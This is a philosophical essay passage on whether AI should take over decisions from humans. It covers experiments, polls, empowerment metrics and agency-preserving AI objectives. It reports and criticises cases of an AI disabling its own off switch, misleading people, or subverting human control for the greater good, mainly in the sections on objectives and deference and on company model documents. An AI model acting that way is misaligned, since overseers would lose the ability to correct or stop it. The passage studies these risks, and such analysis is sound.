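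The planetary scientist Ian Crawford thinks astronauts are more efficient than robots. In Farsight's *Farewell to the astronaut*, he points out that the Curiosity rover moves about 13 times more slowly than a crawling human, and that the InSight lander spent two years trying to dig a 17-inch hole on Mars. This is a good reason to send people while robots are clumsy, but it would no longer apply once a robot could dig as well as an astronaut. The three plans assume an AI that does everything better.

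At an online colloquium held by the transhumanist organisation Terasem on July 20, 2025, the anniversary of the first Moon landing, host Giulio Prisco asked whether people should still want to send human astronauts to colonise space or should leave it to AI. Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) later published a summary of the colloquium, which he edited.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared exploration with weightlifting. A forklift is the right tool for someone who only wants to move heavy objects, but using one defeats the purpose of lifting weights to get stronger. Mizrahi argued that exploration lets people develop virtues such as courage and perseverance, and that they would lose this chance if machines did all the exploring. He also warned of "agency laundering", in which a company blames its AI for harm that is the company's responsibility, such as space debris.

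The weightlifting comparison works well for individuals but is harder to apply to a species, since nobody gets stronger by watching someone else exercise, and very few people would ever join a crew. People could also learn courage by climbing mountains, at far less expense. Mizrahi's argument therefore supports letting volunteers explore, and perhaps giving them ships, more than it supports putting humans in charge of every expedition.

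Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer, argued that humans must go to space because of what they bring with them. Buzz Aldrin took communion on the Moon, Alan Shepard played golf there, and another astronaut traced his daughter's initials in the dust. Moore's principle helps explain the last example. A rover could trace the same letters in the same place, so the difference comes from a father tracing them while thinking of his child.

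The Outer Space Treaty, the main agreement on space law, deals with the rights and duties of states. Hanlon argues that the law will start to serve people and communities only when people are in space to claim their rights. This matters if humans are going to live there anyway, but it is a weak reason to send them, because if only machines went, no humans would be there to need such rights. Her claim that AI is predictable, while humans are not, also fits poorly with Mizrahi's warning that an AI's goals might not match ours.

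The other defenders of human settlement left much of the work to machines. Frank White, who wrote about how seeing Earth from space changes astronauts, wanted robots to go first and build habitats for a large migration. Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, expected a Martian colony of perhaps 50,000 people to need AI so that each settler could do the work of many specialists. He thought the purpose of settling space was to extend human freedom. Asked about superintelligent AIs that refused to be tools, Zubrin said this was possible but that the present danger was tyrants using AI for surveillance. His answer leaves open what the settlers would do if the AI did not need them.

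In a talk addressed to future AIs, the physicist Frank Tipler told them that they would colonise space. He said they would eventually have to convert all matter into energy, including the Earth and any humans still on it, to control how the universe ends. They would then have unlimited computing power and a duty to bring every human who had ever lived back to life in a simulation. Few physicists accept this cosmology, which also conflicts with the endless expansion that Ord's estimates assume. Its picture of value is still a striking extreme, in which humans get eternal life and a kind of presence but have no say in the process that provides them.

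Tipler had also suggested that people who wanted to join the expansion could become uploads, copies of human minds running on computers. Including humans would then take fewer resources, since most of what a crew needs goes to keeping bodies alive. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a single gram of diamond could in principle store the minds of everyone in Britain along with all the world's data, so a probe could carry human passengers with almost no added mass. There is a separate dispute about whether those passengers would be the volunteers themselves or only copies. Stefano Vaj, another speaker, thought that anyone who would accept teleportation that destroys the original body should accept uploading too. He did not count operating a distant rover from home as human expansion.

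Prisco has become more favourable to sending machines. In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025), he observes that robots need no food or air and can back up their knowledge. He still wants human spaceflight to continue, for the instrumental reasons that forecasts about AI may be wrong and that crewed missions inspire young people to become scientists and engineers. In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025), he adds that younger enthusiasts have a legitimate wish to go themselves, and proposes that biological humans settle the solar system over the rest of this century and AIs take over the longer journeys later.

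Even if his timetable delayed every interstellar launch until 2100, humanity would lose less than one part in 60 million of what it could otherwise reach. Lasting losses would begin only after that, if people still wanted to go along and the AI had to build slower ships for them.

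## What people's choices and survey answers show

In the three-plan example, the best plan depended on how much welfare people would give up for a larger human role. Economists have measured something like this tradeoff on a small scale by offering people money to let someone else decide. Philosophers have surveyed people about the experience machine, and pollsters have asked Americans whether they would want to live under a superintelligence.

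### Paying to keep a decision

A shop owner may refuse to let her manager choose the stock because she thinks he has poor taste or won't work as hard at it as she would. We then can't tell from her refusal whether she values deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) removed such reasons in an experiment with students in Zurich, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

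Two players share a project that may succeed or fail. Whoever runs it picks one of two versions, each better for a different player, and pays for effort, which makes success more likely. One player starts out in charge. Before she knows how much effort the other would put in, she states the minimum for which she would hand him the project. If he would put in less, she keeps it, so she does not have to guess how hard he will work. She has therefore treated running the project herself and letting him run it with exactly that minimum effort as equally good gambles.

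Later she sees both gambles again as plain lotteries, with the same chances and payouts but nothing to decide. For each one, she names the smallest certain payment she would take instead. If she cared only about the money, the two payments should be equal. Suppose she values the first lottery at 100 points and the second at 117. That means she demanded an extra 17 points to give up the decision. Her attitude to risk cannot explain this, because she faces the same risks both times. The average gap in the experiment was about this size, and a large majority of participants put some value on the decision itself.

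In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants also estimated the chance of each. Based on those estimates, people who wanted only to maximise their expected winnings would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. The participants did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves.

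The comparison uses people's own estimates, so it already allows for overconfidence. The 2012 draft of *The Control Premium* separated overconfidence from the wish for control. Participants were 20 percent more likely to bet on themselves than people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have been. Overconfidence accounted for some of that difference, but 34 percent of it could be explained only by a wish for control.

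In the quiz, the participant decides whom to bet on either way. She pays for a result that depends on her own knowledge, which is close to what Sen meant by success through one's own efforts. In the Zurich experiment, people pay to be the one who decides. The ship's navigator may want both, while a passenger who wants a vote on the destination may care only about deciding.

Part of the payment may also reflect a wish to avoid interference from other people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a finding by Neri and Rommeswinkel that people prefer others not to affect what they earn. This is close to Pettit's complaint about the kind master. It also makes the results harder to apply to AI, because the other player in these experiments was human and, in Zurich, had interests that partly conflicted with the participant's. People might demand less to give up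 a decision to an AI that had no interests of its own, or more because they found it alien.

The same paper describes work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could adjust the predictions slightly. This result is uncomfortable for defenders of agency. If people stop objecting once they can make small changes, an AI could win their cooperation by offering adjustments that change nothing important, so that they feel in charge while having very little agency.

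Later experimenters measured how much teams, rather than individuals, value decision rights. Teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, and often placed no measurable value on it. Teams that had trouble agreeing valued it very highly. Of all these experiments, the ones on teams come closest to self-government, although a few students put together for an afternoon have no common history and no descendants to think about.

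### The experience machine with the starting point reversed

Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. They might refuse because they value real life, or because they value the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard separated these explanations in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) with a scenario in which people are already plugged in. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door one Saturday morning, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

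De Brigard gave small groups of students different versions of the scenario. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. Of those told that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59 percent stayed, as did 46 percent of those told nothing about their real lives. Half stayed even when told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. This result is the most informative, because leaving offered both reality and luxury.

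Dan Weijers thought the reversed case had only shifted the bias the other way, because people were now attached to life in the machine. In a 2014 paper, he tried to favour neither side by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in the machine and half outside it. They were to consider only what was best for him. In Nozick's original case, 84 percent of Weijers's participants had refused to plug in, but opinion on the stranger's case was almost evenly divided.

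In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven varied the device instead of the starting point. Roughly seven in ten people refused the experience machine, but only about half refused a pill that would give them similar experiences. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved how well they functioned in general. People seem to mind artificial help much less when they can still do things in the world.

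The correction lowers the share of people who refuse the machine from more than four in five to about half. The remaining refusals are too weak as evidence to refute hedonism by themselves. But if everyone were a hedonist, we would expect fewer people to turn down a machine that offers better experiences.

The correction may remove some things worth keeping. Someone who leaves the machine loses every friend she has ever had, and staying for their sake isn't obviously irrational. Cohen would say she values these particular people, not just the amount of friendship in her life. Whether her attachment is a bias depends on whether he was right.

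De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, also points to risk aversion as an influence on people's answers, and to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. But those users build houses and meet other people, so they show that someone can do without physical surroundings, not without agency. None of the three machine studies isolates agency either. Nozick's result machine would make a better survey question because it removes only people's part in what happens.

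### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general check for this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They would ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and she ought to explain why. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she merely prefers what she is used to. Their main example was intelligence, where people who object to making everyone more intelligent rarely want everyone to be less intelligent.

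Here the quantity could be the share of important decisions that humans make. Someone who opposes giving AI a larger share can ask whether people should take some decisions back from computers, such as which card payments to block as fraudulent. If she thinks they shouldn't, she needs a reason to think the share in 2026 happens to be right.

She may well have one. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can bring its own disadvantages or add new risks, and she can point out that a handover may be irreversible. This is a good answer, but it gives only an instrumental reason to avoid a handover.

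Someone who would not give up control today to gain five years of life could test whether she values control for its own sake by imagining people whose society an AI has run well for two hundred years. The AI offers to return control to them, but warns that they will live five years less on average if they accept. If she thinks they should decline, she seems to be defending whatever arrangement exists. If she thinks they should accept, she passes the test, and also shows that she considers self-government worth at least five years of life.

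### What Americans tell pollsters

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked just over 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68 percent want humans to make all major decisions and that 59 percent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A world without work appeals to 20 percent and puts off 65 percent, with the rest unsure, and 45 percent want no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

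Some of these people object to being governed by such systems but not to the systems themselves. Since 59 percent reject a world run by superintelligent AI and 45 percent want no superintelligent agents, at least 14 percent reject such a world without saying they want no such agents. Likewise, at least 9 percent want humans to make all major decisions but did not reject an AI-run world. This second group may have been unsure, or may have had different things in mind when answering the two questions.

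Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI that has gone well. That may be true of many of them, but it is hard to be certain, because people do not always accept a question's premise. Someone asked about a world without work may picture losing her wages even if the pollster describes abundance, and someone asked about a superintelligence running the world may picture it going wrong. Their objections would then be about welfare, even if they didn't say so.

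Other polls have the same difficulty. Days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter could oppose this because she fears for her job or distrusts those companies. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 64 percent of US adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would drop their objection once they had the proof with people who never would. The word "controllable" also complicates the result, because people who can control an AI have not handed control over to it.

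Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible if people who would press the button are happy to keep the AI they already have, but a politician could give quite different impressions by quoting one or the other.

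Pollsters could ask a better question by describing an AI government that had kept people healthier and safer than elected ones for fifty years. They could ask respondents whether they would still want people to be able to overrule it, and how many years of life expectancy they would give up for that power. The answers would at least be about agency, though respondents would still be guessing about an unfamiliar situation.

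### How many insiders favour handover

Williams contrasts handover's unpopularity among the public with Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. The estimate is less precise than this suggests. Parekh reports that it covers people outside the labs who hold some version of the view, and the views Teslo describes range from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to accepting one to avoid something worse. Her essay opens with a man at a big AI lab who calls the permanent disempowerment of humanity "not my preferred outcome" but sees no alternative. People like him hold some version of the view but would have to say no if a pollster asked whether they wanted a handover.

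The estimate rests on Teslo's conversations in her first weeks in San Francisco, not on a survey. Nobody has a list of who belongs to the AI safety community, and people with strong opinions about handover may be the most willing to discuss it with a writer. Even a random sample of fifty people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Mowshowitz names insiders on the other side, including Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitoring. These examples are consistent with the estimate, which already puts most of the community outside the handover camp. Teslo's conversations are good evidence that someone new to the city can easily find people who expect or want a handover, but weak evidence of how many there are.

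### From what people want to what an AI should do

The laboratory results show that some people value control for more than what it brings them, since they pay for it even after the experimenter has removed the other reasons to want it. An instrumentalist therefore can't deny that some people want agency for its own sake, but she can still use the debunking argument to claim that they are mistaken.

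In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. Critics have long objected that "desirable" means worth desiring, and that people desire many things that are not, such as revenge on someone who has already apologised. Mill's claim is more reasonable if he meant that widespread desire is evidence rather than proof. But then people's desire for agency is only one piece of evidence about its value, and a philosopher who has thought hard about the question may give it little weight.

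This result is hard to apply to larger choices. If people would give up 15 percent of their welfare for a human role, they would accept the shared venture, which scored 3 points below the probes, but reject using human crews throughout, which scored 30 points below. But the students gave up part of a small sum in a single session. They also got to make a decision of their own, whereas a voter in a self-governing humanity gets a tiny share of a collective decision. She might give up less for that share, or much more if she cares about her people as Quezon did.

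Quick answers also don't show what people would want after thinking it over. The political scientist James Fishkin has tried to address this with deliberative polls. A random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. Their opinions often change. A deliberative poll on handover could show whether people still oppose handover after hearing the best case for it. The poll would still involve far less reflection than Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition requires, and if the AI wrote the briefing material, it might largely determine the result.

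An AI meant to act for these people would still have reason to consider their wish to decide. On a desire theory of welfare, even an AI that aimed only at their welfare would have to count frustrating that wish as a loss.

Someone who acts for others also owes them some deference about what they want. A lawyer may tell a client that she is foolish to refuse a settlement, but cannot sign it for her. An AI that took control from people because it doubted that their wish to keep it had philosophical worth would be treating them more like wards than clients. The same comparison supports listening to the 20 percent who would welcome a world without work. The AI could let them stop working while others carried on, but unless the two groups lived apart, it could not let one live under human self-government and the other under AI rule.

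Attitudes also differ between countries. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. In the United States, 60 percent opposed the idea, while 51 percent of European and 75 percent of Chinese respondents supported it.

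## How an AI could be made to protect human agency

An AI that pursues a fixed objective will leave decisions to people only if the objective, or some limit on how the AI pursues it, gives it a reason to. A lawyer, by contrast, does not need a special instruction to let her client be the one who signs a settlement.

### Why a value left out of the objective suffers

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose objective covers only part of what people care about. In the model, the world is a list of attributes, such as health and leisure, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI keeps changing the world to score better on the attributes its objective includes.

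Suppose the AI has reached a final state in which an omitted attribute is still above its lowest possible level. The AI could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective does mention. This would increase its score, so the state was not final. Therefore, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in any final state. The AI lowers these attributes to free the resources that sustain them, not because its objective penalizes them.

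Suppose an AI divides 50 units of resources between people's comfort and their agency, but its objective includes only comfort. Agency uses resources because the AI has to explain its plans, wait for votes and build what people chose. Each attribute is worth the square root of the resources it receives, so each additional unit adds less value than the last.

| Spent on comfort | Spent on agency | AI's score | Value to people |
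|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 8 |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 49 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

People gain until the AI has divided the resources equally. After that, everything it does makes them worse off, although its score keeps rising. A trial that ended early would therefore make the AI look excellent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but give it only two of these to pursue. Whichever two they choose, users and designers are eventually worse off than at the start.

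In the table, the loss is limited because spending on agency cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the total value can fall below any given level. This holds when changing the world too far in any direction would lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for people.

The result assumes that the objective never changes, that the AI pursues it to the limit, and that the attributes compete for the same resources. The last assumption is doubtful for agency. If Mill was right that taking part in public decisions makes people more capable, cutting their agency would also reduce their welfare, so an AI that aimed only at welfare would leave them only as much agency as their welfare required. An instrumentalist would accept that if the AI judged welfare correctly, but a pluralist would not.

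Adding agency to the list does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an AI whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which that objective can still be catastrophic for them. For example, such an AI might measure agency by the number of votes people cast, and hold constant referendums to raise that number.

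### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called empowerment. It is the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that an observer learns about one thing by finding out another. If *A* is the action, *S* is the later state and *H* is uncertainty in bits, then

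empowerment = the maximum of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* given *A*),

where the maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose among her actions.

Suppose a navigator has four buttons, and each sends the ship to a different planet. If she presses each equally often, an observer who cannot see the buttons has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the destination. Seeing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four buttons lead to the same planet, the observer already knows the destination, and the navigator's empowerment is 0 bits.

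Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. The general definition also covers unreliable controls. With two buttons and two planets, a navigator who reaches the planet she chose 90 percent of the time has 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked.

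Engineers like empowerment as a measure because an AI can use it without knowing what anyone wants. A robot that unlocks a door increases a person's empowerment whichever room she wants to reach.

### What the measure misses

Empowerment counts options that nobody has any use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. An AI can block all four goals and give her a board of seven switches that control nothing she cares about. At each step she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Or the AI can freeze the switches and let her reach any of the four goals, which produces only 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised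 her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. Raz's man in the pit would also score well if he had enough trivial choices.

Persuasion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI leaves all four planets open but talks the navigator into choosing the first one 97 percent of the time. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because it depends on how she could choose, not how she does. Some researchers instead use "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information given how people actually behave. If she picks each of the other planets 1 percent of the time, her effective empowerment is only 0.24 bits. It would also be 0.24 bits if she had studied all four planets for years and simply preferred the first, so neither measure distinguishes manipulation from an informed preference.

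A person's options can also include power over other people. Someone whose neighbour will obey any of 1,024 orders gains 10 bits of empowerment from this, and the measure doesn't count what the neighbour loses. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in simulated grids of 25 squares, where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued his own goals. Assistants trained to increase the user's effective empowerment left the bystander less empowered than an assistant acting at random would have in 27 to 56 percent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. For assistants that worked out the user's goal and pursued it, the figure was 49 to 96 percent.

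The 96 percent came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suspect these assistants treated his movements as interference with the user's goal. In other layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him never helped the user.

When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where he had previously lost out, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They chose to weight the two people equally, and they point out that there is no correct answer to whose empowerment should come first.

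### Protecting agency as a separate aim

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) objected to the view, held by many researchers at the time, that an AI is safe if it does what people intend, because a capable AI can change those intentions. Intentions are easier to satisfy when they are fewer and more predictable, so an AI scored on satisfying them will do better if it narrows them. They concluded that designers should evaluate agency separately from the AI's other goals and penalise any loss of agency, even if this reduces economic gain.

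Mitelut and colleagues illustrated the argument with simulations of people taking recommendations from AI systems. The systems used temporal-difference learning, revising their estimates of how good an action was as results came in. Although the systems were truthful and coerced nobody, chance biases in their recommendations could still grow and affect people's agency. When the systems could also affect what people valued, they changed people's goals drastically, even though their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers suggested building in a fixed limit on an AI's influence over values.

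Such simple simulations show that the process is possible but not how strongly it would affect real people, who also argue with their friends and get bored with advice. Any limit on influence also has to specify which influences are harmful. A teacher who passes on a love of astronomy has changed her pupil's values, and few people would want to forbid an AI tutor from doing the same. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that an AI might pre-empt people's agency merely by predicting their choices accurately enough. That is hard to accept, because a man can know what his sister will order for breakfast without making the decision for her.

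They also thought that AI systems would increasingly have to judge whether people were losing agency, because people could not foresee the effects of superhuman AI well enough to judge for themselves. An AI would then be deciding whether an AI had too much influence.

### Measuring power by the goals people can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids the problem of the useless switches by including goals in the measure. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates how likely she would be to achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people will do. It squares these probabilities (the exponent is adjustable), adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose any of four planets and be sure of getting there has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, as before. If she can only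 choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between a different pair of the planets, her probability of reaching any given planet is at most ½. The squares then add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

If no goal on the list concerns the seven switches, they add nothing to a person's power. But someone has to write the list, and an AI with any say in it could favour goals that are easy to provide for.

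*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) compares whole populations using a measure that gives most weight to the people with the least power, and a parameter sets how strongly it does so. At a setting of 1, if an AI takes away a person's last choice between two things, no gain to one other person who also had just one such choice can make up for it, but gains to two such people could. In general, at a setting of *x*, no gains to 2ˣ − 1 such people can make up for her loss, so ensuring that gains to everybody else on Earth couldn't do so would take a setting of about 33. The AI's objective would then depend almost entirely on the power of the very weakest.

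Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulated world to increase a human's power without telling it where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. Doing the same for a settlement with thousands of residents would be far harder, because the AI would have to estimate each person's chance of achieving an enormous number of goals.

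### Training and testing assistants

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of empowerment to coding assistants. Such an assistant often writes a long block of code, gets one assumption wrong and leaves the programmer to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when it reached a real decision.

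One coding assistant was trained on programs that people had written, each cut off at a random point. A language model estimated how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation that stayed above a chosen level of probability and to leave the rest to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31 percent more often.

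The method treats text as important when it is hard to predict. This is sensible for programming, where the predictable parts are mostly routine, but it would be a poor guide in politics. If a woman had voted for the same party all her life, an assistant following this rule would fill in her ballot for her because her vote is easy to predict.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well 25 existing models supported their users' agency. They used a language model to help write 3,000 test messages, 500 for each of six behaviours, and had another model grade the replies. The table gives the average scores.

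| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with making money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a message full of facts | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
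| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent. Scores on maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90 percent for versions of Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 percent for versions of Claude 4. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

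The benchmark also depends on contested ideas about agency. In the tests on important decisions, the user explains why she wants the model to decide, such as stress, and the model loses points if it decides for her. But she has decided to let someone else choose, and a model that refuses makes her take part against her will. On the other hand, perhaps a model should not tell someone to leave her job after reading one message. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about such cases and advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

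### An objective, a constraint or deference

A superintelligence could have human agency as one term in its objective, treat it as a constraint while pursuing something else, or defer to what people decide. Suppose a settlement of 1,000 people has an assembly that anyone may attend, and an AI that could run the settlement without the assembly. Attendance has fallen from 600 to 200 because most people would rather garden or play music.

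If agency is a term in the AI's objective, the AI adds it to welfare with some weight. Suppose the designers measure agency by attendance and count each extra person at the assembly as 3 units. Someone who would rather be elsewhere loses 1 unit of welfare by going. If a unit of agency is worth half a unit of welfare, each reluctant person the AI compels to attend raises its score by 0.5 (3 × 0.5 − 1), so it will compel all 800. A subtler AI might create small emergencies that only the assembly could resolve. People would then take part because the AI had arranged it, which is close to the opposite of forming their own aims.

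Designers can avoid this by measuring people's options instead of how often they use them, since a person who stays at home could still have gone. But an AI that maximises options has a reason to stop people from giving them up. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with their objective to ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. With a patient person who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, it would wait for the order and one confirmation, which seems reasonable. They also expect it to let people pause it in most cases, but to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of the power its help gives them. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve their goals.

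Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased human power as the AI measured it. Anyone who wants people to have the final say would consider an AI that removes its own off switch a failure, however many other options it provides.

Under a constraint, the AI promotes welfare but may not let agency fall below a certain level. This works well in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where any improvement in the AI's score is a real improvement for people if the AI leaves unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective, and the objective values the remaining ones as people do. But designers would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they all are.

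A constraint can also force people to take part. If the rule requires 500 people at the assembly and only 200 want to come, the AI has to bring in another 300. A rule about the AI's own conduct, such as never barring anyone from the assembly and never overturning its votes, respects agency in Pettit's sense and compels nobody, but it lets the assembly die out. Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint protecting human power may be impossible to satisfy. In an epidemic, for example, people lose power if the AI confines them to their homes and lose it if they fall ill, so a rule against any loss would leave no permitted course of action. Such a rule would also protect a tyrant's power.

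An AI designed to defer to people carries out their decisions and lets them change its instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a series of reviews where people can give the AI a new objective or switch it off. If the AI could do unlimited damage between two reviews, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, people can make steady gains by telling it at each review to pursue whatever they currently care about most. This works only if the AI does not interfere with the reviews and people have time to hold them, which they would not if a superintelligence rebuilt a planet in a week.

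A deferential AI would not force anyone to attend the assembly, but it typically fails by letting people end their own agency or someone else's. If the 200 people who still attend voted to close the assembly permanently and leave the AI in charge, or ordered it to take the vote away from the other 800, a purely deferential AI would obey. The AI might also have drafted the motion so persuasively that nobody thought of opposing it. Designers could reduce these dangers by requiring a vote of all 1,000 people and making any transfer of power expire after ten years unless people renewed it. But those rules are constraints, and the AI would have to enforce them even against a majority that wanted to remove them.

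### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. Askell and Carlsmith put human oversight first in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic issued in 2026 and uses to train Claude. They say Claude should not undermine appropriate ways for humans to check and correct AI, even when it is confident that doing so would be right. Claude may still object, since they do not require blind obedience.

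The reasons for this priority are instrumental. Askell and Carlsmith put this kind of safety first because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values or false beliefs without anyone knowing. They do not consider it ultimately more important than ethics, and they limit the priority to the current period of AI development. Anthropic is therefore asking Claude to hold to oversight even when its own calculations point against it, much as Mill thought people should hold to virtue.

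Under the constitution, Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", respect choices it would not make itself, and support people's empowerment by default. Some of the reasons given are instrumental, such as keeping power more evenly distributed. Another is the hope for a society that more people help shape, which could be valued as a means to better lives or for its own sake. The constitution does not use this philosophical distinction, and a welfarist and a pluralist could both accept what it says.

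OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and should not steer them towards an agenda. More recent versions add that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and they rule out using the models to undermine human autonomy. This is the closest either company comes to asserting a terminal value, but the Spec states it as a principle without saying why control matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an instrumental reason for making the rules public, since people can then question how an AI treats them and help to improve it.

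The Spec also treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's mission, not as a goal for its models to pursue on their own initiative. In an online discussion of Anthropic's document, *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter says that several acquaintances prefer this approach. They fear that an AI with its own long-term goals could decide it must subvert human control for the greater good. An AI that deeply values human agency poses the same danger. If voters were about to hand over power permanently, such an AI might override them to preserve their ability to choose, whereas an AI that only followed instructions would let them go ahead.

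## Whether such an AI should be built

A superintelligence could be misaligned, or it could serve people's welfare well and still leave them with much less agency. Someone deciding whether to build one has to allow for both possibilities. A simple calculation shows when the loss of agency would change the decision.

### When agency changes the decision

Let *p* be the chance that the AI would be aligned. If it is, people gain welfare worth *W* but lose agency worth *A*. If it is not, they lose *D*. If not building counts as 0, building is better on average when

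*p*(*W* − *A*) − (1 − *p*)*D* > 0.

As long as *A* is smaller than *W*, this is the same as

*p* > *D*/(*D* + *W* − *A*).

Suppose *W* is 100 and *D* is 900, so that failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good.

| Value of the lost agency (*A*) | Build only if *p* is above | Chance of failure must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 40 | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 80 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
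| 100 or more | no *p* is high enough | no risk is low enough |

People who think agency matters only as a means to welfare set *A* at 0, because *W* already allows for any welfare they lose by having less say. A pluralist who sets it at 40 needs a chance of alignment of about 94 percent instead of 90. That looks like a small change, but it cuts the risk of failure she should accept by more than a third. (Failure would destroy people's agency too, so she should also add 40 to *D*, but this barely moves the bar.)

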